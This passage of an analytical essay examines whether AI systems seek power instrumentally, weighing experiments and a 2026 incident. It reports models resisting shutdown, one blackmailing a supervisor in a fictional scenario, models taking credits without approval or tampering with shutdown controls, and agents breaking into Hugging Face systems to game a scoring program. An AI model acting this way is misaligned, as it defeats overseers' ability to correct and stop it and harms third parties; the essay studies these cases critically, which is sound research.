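In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales considers the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility, a version of Omohundro's argument about vulnerabilities. He concludes that it fails. Tarsney is also sceptical of such arguments, but he still assumes expected utility maximization because it is the standard account of what it means to pursue goals rationally.

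If Bales is right, we have less reason to think real machines will resemble the agents in Tarsney's model or the original theorem. His argument is much less of a problem for Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which covers agents that choose badly. But nearly all the agents on their list still give every outcome a score, even if they don't choose the highest-scoring one. An agent that can't compare some outcomes would need a separate proof.

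Such an agent might not avoid shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to prefer one future to another only if they would run for the same length of time in both. Our robot might then prefer the garden to the kitchen but have no preference between either of them and an early shutdown. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to shut down early, rearranging the rewards wouldn't change how often it did so, and it wouldn't be retargetable away from shutdown. Developers would still need a way to train a capable agent to form and keep such preferences.

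## What does the behaviour of trained AI systems add?

Trained AI systems add direct evidence about machines that an optimizing process produced. Biologists infer that selection improved an animal's feeding, and economists assume that a firm maximizes profit, but AI developers choose an objective and run a program that adjusts a system until it scores higher. Researchers can give the same system different tasks, run it a thousand times and read much of its reasoning. They have found that some systems evade shutdown or take resources against instructions, but mostly to finish a task or pass a test that someone set them.

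### Reward in training and reward as a goal

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, then train it on examples of good answers. After that, they often use reinforcement learning to reward it for good results.

A system that learns from reward need not end up wanting reward, as Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target*. One of the methods he discusses, REINFORCE, shows why. The program takes an action a, receives a reward R, and changes its settings by

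α × R × ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability of the action, ∇ log π(a) is the change in the settings that makes the action more likely, and α controls the size of the step. Suppose a program has one setting for each of two doors and is equally likely to choose either. If it goes left and receives a reward of 1, with α set to 1, its chance of going left next time rises to about 73%. If the reward is 0, the settings stay the same.

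The reward only determines how much the program changes. The program doesn't have to represent reward or prefer more of it. After many rounds, it may go left to get reward, to get whatever is behind the left door, or out of something like habit.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing it without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. A similar test distinguishes a miser, who values money for its own sake, from a man saving for a house.

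In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a program's behaviour without teaching it to predict the results of its actions. His argument applies less well to a program that learns to predict reward and then searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such a program would be much more like the agents in the original power-seeking theorem.

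An objective can also contain instrumental goals from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For example, a shopkeeper might reward an ordering program for keeping the shelves full, because full shelves usually help sales. The program could then learn to pile up stock that nobody buys. Because the shopkeeper had built the value of stock into the reward, the program would only appear to have discovered for itself that resources are useful.

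### Do models resist being switched off?

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists resistance to shutdown among "suggestive evidence" that AI systems already appear to pursue instrumental goals. The best-known experiments are by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the 2026 version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the models were told that using the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions.

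The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers made clear that it should accept shutdown even if that interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

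The researchers observed that the models avoided the shutdown and kept working. The claim that the models wanted to survive is an interpretation. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Similarly, a decorator who is asked to finish a ceiling today and told that the power will go off at noon may run a cable from next door without meaning to defy anyone.

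Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this reading on three models. Resistance disappeared when they made the priority clear and explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a better system. In another version, the request came only after the models had submitted their answers, and they complied every time. If these models value survival for its own sake, they evidently value it much less than following instructions.

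But a model that evades shutdown because it still has problems to solve is treating survival as a means, much as Bostrom describes, and has no reason to keep running once it has submitted its answers. So evidence against a survival drive isn't evidence against instrumental convergence. The possibility that the models misunderstood their instructions is a bigger problem for the claim, because a model that interpreted its instructions as a request to solve the problems first isn't resisting the user.

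Ambiguity explains the resistance of o3 and GPT-5 fairly well, since one clarifying sentence almost eliminated it. It explains Grok 4's resistance less well, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test that model. A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that a clear instruction leaves survival just as useful for the task and only gives the model a stronger reason to accept shutdown. That is fair, but it supports only Goal Realization, the claim that survival would help. Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents will do, and in most of these models an ordinary instruction was enough to change what the model did.

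The evidence from more dramatic scenarios is harder to interpret. In a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, objects that harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the experiment may have measured problem-solving. Some models also reasoned about their value to the company, not about their own interests. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak, and concludes that this evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

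*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions instead. For example, we might become suspicious of a model that recommended replacing every outdated system except itself.

### What happens when the honest route is closed?

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave models more ordinary work. One of the seven tasks was to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. The official solution included asking for an extension, but the model could also take credits from another team without the required approval. In another task, the model had to finish some analyses before its machine went out of service, and could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time.

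The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of each of seven jobs, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the jobs accounted for 85% of the cases.

When the researchers blocked the official solution, so that a model could complete the job only by taking a forbidden shortcut, the shortcut rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, much more than with any other change. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. These figures imply that the models took the shortcut in less than 4% of runs when the official solution was available, even counting versions of the task in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

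The researchers directly observed whether models acquired resources, by checking whether the credits had moved instead of relying on the model's account of its motives. They say that their label, "IC behaviour", describes a type of action, not its cause. The effect of blocking the official route suggests that models often took resources because the job required them. This is good evidence that some models will break a rule to get something they need. It is much weaker evidence that they gather resources in case they are useful later, since a model that did so would have a reason to take the credits even when it didn't need them.

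The jobs were also short, and a model that will stop working in an hour has little use for a large budget. The low rates therefore don't show what the same models would do if they had years to use what they gained.

The experiment comes closer than the shutdown studies to a test of instrumental convergence because the jobs had different objectives. But every model had the more general goal of completing whatever job it received. A better test would train otherwise identical models to have quite different final goals and see whether they tried to acquire the same things.

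### What were the Hugging Face agents after?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' reasoning. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, took part in the investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote while working.

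They used AI to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
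| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI classified about 60% of the agents as mainly seeking to understand or access the scoring program, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. The model that did much of the analysis had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

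Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the required way, and they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. This put them in much the same position as the models whose official route was blocked, and they too looked for another way to finish.

These agents were observed gaining control of computers they had no permission to use. Their main aim seems to have been a passing score, though this is an interpretation, with a good deal of support in their own reasoning. Their behaviour supports part of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument better than the laboratory studies do, because a narrow goal led them to acquire resources on a large and harmful scale when no experimenter had set this up as the obvious choice.

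The behaviour of the 700 agents is much less useful as evidence of convergence. METR estimates that about 95% of them were copies of a single research model. They had similar goals, shared their discoveries and assigned one another work. They are therefore closer to one case than to 700 independent ones, and they don't show that agents with different final goals would behave the same way.

Some of the evidence suggests a broader interest in power. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their tasks but hoped to find something useful and pass it on. They may have learned this behaviour in training, though. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

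The agents didn't consistently try to survive. Several risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. One still had a very large budget but believed it had lost its chance of passing, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Sacrifice makes sense for an agent that values only a passing score, since continuing to run is useless once it can't pass.

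The agents' attention to the scoring program does not clearly count against Turner, even though a test score resembles a reward. Their instructions warned that they would fail if they used the wrong method, so an agent that was only following instructions also had a reason to attend to the score. To apply Turner's test, we would have to offer an agent a choice between a real solution that the program would reject and a fake one that it would accept. Agents with impossible tasks never had that choice, because there was no real solution to choose.

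### Models that have read about power-seeking AI

A language model may also resist shutdown because it has learned from its training text that AI systems do this. The text can include film plots about rebellious computers, Bostrom's arguments and reports of earlier shutdown experiments. If models imitate this material, people's expectations about AI help cause the behaviour that seems to confirm them.

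Models could imitate humans in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The models may have picked up a human tendency to protect others, including strangers. The researchers also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents. Under either explanation, a model could keep another system running without doing so as a means to another goal.

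In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested how writing about AI influences the models trained on it. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They then asked the models 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation. Each question had two possible answers, and the misaligned one would help with many goals, such as by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

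The researchers based some questions on articles and others on textbooks. They generated millions of documents in which AI systems faced the situations in the article-based questions and behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
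| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Avoiding shutdown was equally useful for every model in the questions, so the large differences between the models must come mainly from their training data. The low scores in the last row are especially striking for the textbook questions, because the researchers hadn't generated any documents about those situations.

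The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so an average of 45% or 51% doesn't show that a model generally favours power. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion too, so we can't tell which part mattered.

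Some of the effect lasted through further training in how to behave as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. They also found that adding the stories in some other ways did produce a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

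These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages don't show how much of a large agent's behaviour comes from imitation. Imitation is a plausible explanation of the blackmail result, because a story about a doomed computer that discovers an affair could easily come from a film. But the agents' task explains much better than imitation why hundreds of them sought the details of one particular scoring program.

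Imitation is harder to rule out for the models that took credits from another team. Their behaviour depended on whether they needed the credits, which suggests that they were choosing a means to an end. But people also break rules more often when they can't get what they need honestly, and they have written a lot about doing so. Even if every story about AI were removed from the training text, the models could still learn this behaviour from what people have written about each other.

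## How much is agreement worth when the models share an assumption?

When several models share an assumption, the value of their agreement depends mostly on how well researchers have tested that assumption. If they haven't tested it, a fourth field that reaches the same conclusion as three others may add nothing, and can even make the conclusion slightly less likely. Philosophers of science have studied this problem since the 1960s as part of robustness analysis, in which researchers change a model's assumptions and check whether its result still holds.

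### True results from false models

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins wanted to understand how several species evolve together in a changing environment. He estimated that a faithful model would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. He proposed instead to build several simple models of the problem, each false in a different way but all sharing one biological assumption. If they gave similar results, he would trust what they agreed on, because "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

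Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He first derived it from two models, then noticed that in both he had solved for the best possible population and ignored genetics. So he added a third model, which followed a single gene with two variants and also supported the claim. But the third model still relied partly on optimization, because he took from the geneticist Ronald Fisher the result that selection generally moves a population towards the gene frequencies with the highest average fitness (on a logarithmic scale).

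Levins also gave an example of agreement that meant very little. Two different models implied that a species that breeds faster will have a smaller population on average. One of them used the standard equation for the size of a population, x:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K.

Here r is the population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and K is the number of animals the environment can support. Levins traced the result in both models to the same unintended effect of r, which also determines how fast a population crashes when it is above K. If hunters also remove a share p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 100 and p = 0.1, that is 50 animals when r = 0.2 and 80 when r = 0.5, so the faster breeders now have the larger population.

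In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments, such as Perrin's different ways of counting molecules. He also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly presume that their methods are independent. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) treats this as the central difficulty. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) repeats one of Wimsatt's examples, which concerns group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it outlast groups that don't. Many evolutionary models implied that group selection makes no difference. Wimsatt argued that this was because they all contained the same hidden bias towards explaining everything at a lower level.

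### From a shared result to a theorem

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's suggestion into a procedure, using a model of predators and prey from the 1920s. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predators had made up a larger share of the fish in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, his model is

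dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = baVP − mP.

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn prey into young. The populations cycle around averages of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, a ratio of rb/m predators for each prey animal. Fishing kills both, which lowers r and raises m. With r = 1, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5, there is one predator for every five prey. If fishing lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, there is one for about every nine. Anything that kills both species indiscriminately therefore favours the prey, which biologists call the Volterra principle.

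Weisberg's procedure has four steps. The modeller finds a result that several models share, looks for the structure that produces it in all of them, works out what that structure stands for in the world, and then checks what would break the connection between the structure and the result. The Volterra principle still holds when the original model is changed so that prey can run short of food, although the model's cycles then no longer go on forever. It also holds when there is a limit to how much each predator can eat.

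Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later derived the principle from a computer model that follows individual animals. This model shares very little mathematics with Volterra's equations, so it looks like a much stronger test. But Houkes and colleagues object that modellers discard a version that fails to show the principle and build a more sophisticated one. The modellers are then using the principle to choose their model, so the model's success can't also count as a test of the principle. The same could happen in any field where a theorist whose model produces no power-seeking concludes that the model must be missing something.

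The procedure ends in a conditional statement, which Weisberg calls a robust theorem. A robust theorem about power might be that, other things equal, an actor with open-ended goals, a long future and an effective means of gaining power will seek power. Even if models from all four fields supported this link between the conditions and the behaviour, we would still need observations to find out whether birds, firms, states and machines meet the conditions.

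Levins's models also all described the same populations, whereas the four fields describe different things. Houkes and colleagues reserve the term "robustness analysis" for cases where researchers start from one model and vary it. They wouldn't apply it to noticing that a model of hot plasma and a model of segregated neighbourhoods happened to share a result. The four fields' models are more closely related than those two, but nobody produced them by systematically varying one original. Their agreement is partly a list of four examples, and four examples chosen for their agreement support a generalization less than four chosen at random.

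### Are the models ever independent enough?

Orzack and Sober made the best-known objection to Levins in 1993. If we know that at least one of a set of models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. In that case, a shared result may reflect only "something common among the frameworks".

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that a model can be partly true. They separate its substantial assumptions, which describe the causes the modeller cares about, from its tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman built a model of why industry gathers in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, he assumed that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists made transport costs proportional to distance instead, and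 also described consumers' tastes differently. Industry still gathered in one place when transport was cheap, firms had strong market power and large-scale production saved a lot of money. Since the two transport assumptions are false in different ways, the result probably doesn't depend on melting.

Kuorikoski and colleagues treat two such assumptions as independent if the modeller has no reason to think they would lead to the same error. They accept that a robust result has no evidential value if the substantial assumptions have no empirical merit.

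Agreement among the four models isn't evidence for maximization itself, whether maximization is a substantial assumption or a tractability assumption. It isn't obvious which it is. If realists and economists think that states and firms really do pursue their aims efficiently, it is a substantial assumption, and agreement between their models can show what follows from it but not whether it is true. If they use it only because it makes the mathematics easier, it is a tractability assumption, and they ought to replace it with others to see whether the conclusion still holds. All four models keep it, so their agreement doesn't show this.

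In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) call robustness analysis "a method of discovery rather than confirmation". Modellers never manage to replace all their false assumptions, so the result might depend on one that remains. The assumptions they try are rarely independent, because they come from the same toolbox and modellers tend to select the ones that give the result they want. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova accept that we could confirm the Volterra principle by intervening in a real population of predators and prey. But then the experiment would be the evidence, and the agreement between models would contribute nothing.

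Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that if a single false assumption ruined a model, no model could represent anything. A physicist who gets the gravitational constant slightly wrong is still describing gravity. They also doubt that modellers are biased towards agreement, since an economist can build a career on showing that a rival's result is fragile. But they share the worry about common frameworks "at least to some extent". They concede that no amount of robustness analysis would help a field that never questioned its core assumptions, though they don't think economics or biology is in that state.

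They are probably right about transport costs. Their point about rivals is less reassuring when the agreement is between fields. An economist has strong reason to attack another economist's model, but very little reason to dispute a similarity between her own field and the study of chimpanzees. Nobody has argued the four-field claim in full, so there has been little to gain from refuting it.

The philosopher Margherita Harris attacked the idea of independence in 2021. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* sets out Harris's argument, which is directed at a 2010 account that Lehtinen co-wrote. Suppose an economist derives the concentration of industry from her core assumptions and the assumption that part of each shipment melts in transit. This obviously makes her more confident that she can derive the same result with ordinary transport costs, because both models share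 the core assumptions and she now has more reason to think that they produce the result. If the derivations were independent, the first wouldn't affect her confidence in the second.

Lehtinen finds the argument cogent, but thinks it takes for granted the conclusion that defenders of robustness want, that a successful derivation should raise our confidence in the core assumptions' role. Lehtinen therefore replaces independence with two rules. We should become more confident that an assumption matters when someone uses it in a new derivation, and less confident when someone derives the same result without it. These rules affect only our beliefs about what follows from what. We still need data to find out whether the assumptions are true.

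The second rule is useful for instrumental convergence. Very large firms can arise through random growth, one simulated state can conquer the rest by following a simple habit, and the retargetability theorem covers agents that choose badly, so none of these cases requires maximization. But a firm that grew large by luck did not seek power, so we have to check that the result without maximization is the same as the result with it.

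In 2018, Jonah Schupbach proposed a more practical standard than independence, under which a new test is valuable if some rival explanation predicts that the result will disappear. For example, if a scale shows 70 kg for a man and we suspect that it shows 70 kg for everyone, we can check by weighing his daughter, but not by weighing him again. Similarly, to test whether an optimization model forces researchers to find power-seeking, we would look for cases where they would find it only if it were there.

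### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the probability that instrumental convergence is true starts at 0.5, and researchers in each of four fields report whether they find power-seeking. They report finding it with probability 0.8 if the thesis is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each report of power-seeking is twice as likely if the thesis is true. Four independent reports of power-seeking are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as likely, which raises the probability of the thesis to 16/17, or about 0.94.

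Now suppose there is also a 0.5 chance that the shared framework produces the report in every field whatever the world is like. The probability of four reports is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.705 if the thesis is true,
0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴ = 0.513 if it is false.

The first figure is only 1.37 times the second, so the probability of the thesis rises from 0.5 to 0.58. A single report would have raised it to 0.56, so the other three fields together add about two percentage points.

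The fourth report slightly lowers the probability that the thesis is true, from 0.587 to 0.579. If ten fields all reported power-seeking, it would fall to 0.53. Even if the thesis is true, each field has a one-in-five chance of missing it, so unanimous agreement among many fields is unlikely unless the framework forces the answer. After four reports, the chance that it does has risen from 50% to 82%. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues described the same effect in police line-ups in 2016. When many witnesses all pick out the same man, it becomes more likely that something about the line-up made them do it.

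Evidence from a method that doesn't depend on the framework helps much more. If the method gave a result twice as likely when the thesis is true as when it is false, that would raise the probability from 0.58 to 0.73.

Disagreement between fields can be as strong evidence as agreement. If three fields report power-seeking and one reports none, the probability is also 0.73, because a framework that forced the answer would have produced it in all four. The three favourable reports therefore count in full, and the unfavourable one offsets only part of their effect.

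| Evidence | Probability that the thesis is true |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One report, which the framework may have forced | 0.56 |
| Four reports, which one shared framework may have forced | 0.58 |
| The same four, plus one favourable result from a separate method | 0.73 |
| Three reports for and one against | 0.73 |
| Four reports, each of which may have been forced by a framework of its own | 0.73 |
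| Four reports, with no chance of forcing | 0.94 |

In the second-to-last row, each field has a separate 0.5 chance of using a framework that forces its answer. Each field is as likely to be biased as in the shared case, but the four reports are much stronger evidence because all four fields would have to go wrong independently to agree on a false answer. The history of borrowing between the fields matters because it bears on whether their biases are independent.

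The illustration simplifies a great deal. A real framework may make a report more likely without making it certain, and its influence may differ between fields. Researchers also can't report dissenting evidence unless they can recognize it, and realists can't if they describe every policy as a way of seeking power.

### What climate scientists have measured

Nobody has measured how dependent the four fields are on each other, but climate scientists have measured the dependence among their models. Research groups run dozens of climate models and often treat agreement between them as a sign of reliability. Many of these models share code, because groups copy from one another or build a new model around another group's atmosphere or ocean component.

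Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman (2013) drew a family tree of climate models using only the temperatures and rainfall the models produced. Models that shared code generally ended up close together. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler (2011) compared 24 models with observations. Many of the models were too warm or too wet in the same places, so averaging them cancelled out less of the error than averaging independent models would. Pennell and Reichler estimated that the 24 models were worth only about eight independent ones.

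With the invented numbers, one independent report doubles the odds of the thesis, while four reports from the shared framework multiply them by only 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for adding up evidence, the four together are worth a little less than half of one independent report.

Pennell and Reichler's ratio of three to one doesn't carry over to the four fields. The two researchers could measure shared errors because every climate model predicts the same quantities, such as the temperature in Cairo, which can be checked against measurements. The four fields don't predict a common quantity. Biology measures territory, economics measures market share, international relations measures armed forces, and AI measures the average reward an agent could obtain. Without a common quantity, we can trace who borrowed from whom, but we can only guess how much the borrowing affects the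 results.

### When a shared assumption does little harm

The best reply to this criticism is that a shared assumption weakens the value of agreement only to the extent that the assumption might be wrong. Nearly all climate models assume that energy is conserved, but this doesn't make their agreement about warming suspicious, because physicists have tested the conservation of energy so thoroughly that it is very unlikely to be a source of error. The models also share rough methods of representing clouds, which are too small to appear on their grids, and those methods could well contain a common mistake.

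A defender of instrumental convergence could say that optimization is more like the conservation of energy. If biologists have good evidence that animals forage efficiently, and economists have good evidence that firms pursue profit, then each field has its own reason to use the model, and the assumption they share would be true. Kuorikoski and colleagues similarly argue that economists use these models because they believe people mostly do pursue their ends, whether on purpose, through selection or because institutions make them do so.

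Separate tests in each field could lower the chance that the framework forces the answer. If they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the invented example, four favourable reports would raise the probability of the thesis to 0.79 instead of 0.58. If they lowered it to 0.01, the probability of the thesis would be 0.92, nearly as high as for independent reports.

This is a sound reply, but the tests have to support the assumptions that produce power-seeking. Krebs's great tits fed fairly efficiently, but that isn't evidence that they have open-ended goals. Nobody doubts that actors need resources, just as nobody doubts the conservation of energy, but the assumption that they go on wanting more is less certain, rather like the assumptions about clouds. Each field also needs its own tests, because evidence that birds feed efficiently doesn't show that governments plan well.

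If each field did have good tests of this kind, most of the support for instrumental convergence would come from the tests, and the agreement would be a convenient summary of them.

### Three explanations of the agreement

The four fields may agree because power is useful for many goals and agents seek it for that reason, or because researchers use the same model. A third possibility is that the actors themselves went through similar processes of selection. In that case, researchers are right to report power-seeking, but the actors needn't have worked out that power would help them.

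Hendrycks develops this idea for machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that selection can work without genes or sex, as long as there is variation, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the ones that customers and armies want. He expects competition to favour systems that gain influence and are hard to control, because companies that check everything a system does will lose to companies that don't. He concludes that advanced AIs will probably become selfish, even if nobody intends it.

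The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two go together in humans. Our ancestors were social primates, and those who rose in the group left more descendants, so evolution gave us both the intelligence to compete and the desire to dominate. In their view, intelligence alone doesn't produce that desire, and machines have no such history, so they have no reason to want to dominate anyone unless people build the desire into them.

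Both articles treat selection as a source of power-seeking, but they disagree about whether machines will undergo the kind that produces it. Zador and LeCun are right that an AI system doesn't inherit a primate's instincts directly, though a language model might pick up something similar from human writing. Hendrycks is right that selection can begin at any time, but the result depends on what it favours. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing those least hostile to people, and within ten generations some of them were whining for human attention. Developers who keep only obedient systems might get something more like Belyaev's foxes than like chimpanzees. Hendrycks's case therefore depends on his claim that competition will stop developers from being so choosy. Evidence about animals can't settle that claim, because it is about how companies and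 governments behave.

Zador and LeCun's argument also doesn't refute Bostrom's. They give a reason to think machines won't want power for its own sake, but Bostrom says machines will seek it as a means to something else, which takes no instinct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no ancestors that fought for rank, and they still took control of other people's computers to pass a test.

The three explanations make different predictions:

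| | Useful means | Shared model | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the agreement come from? | Actors' reasons | Researchers' methods | The history of the actors |
| What happens when power stops being useful? | Actors stop seeking it | No prediction | Actors may carry on for some time |
| What about a capable planner that has never faced competition? | It may still seek power | No prediction | No reason to expect power-seeking |
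| What happens when researchers count behaviour directly? | The pattern remains | The pattern weakens or disappears | The pattern remains, at least among survivors |

The counts of wolves killed by other packs show that a shared model can't explain all of the agreement. They don't help to decide whether wolves fight over territory because it is useful to them or because selection favored fighting over it. Wolves have been competing for a very long time and territory is still useful to them, so both explanations fit the counts.

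These two explanations can also both be true. Selection spreads a habit because the habit helps, so if selection favours power-seeking in many different environments, power must be useful in those environments. This supports something like Thorstad's Goal Realization, but only for the goals of surviving and spreading. It doesn't show that power would help an agent that wanted to prove theorems or paint, or that such an agent would pursue power.

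Selection is also much weaker among firms and states than among animals, so it may explain power-seeking well in one field and badly in another.

Researchers have the best chance of separating the explanations by studying machines, because they can control a machine's history as well as its goal. Ideally they would study a capable system that had never competed with others for survival, resources or copies of itself. If it still gathered resources whenever they would help with its task, and stopped when they wouldn't, selection for power-seeking would be a poor explanation. Current training makes this test difficult, because an agent that once scored well by seizing a computer may have learned a habit of seizing computers. To rule that out, researchers would have to know which behaviour was rewarded during training.
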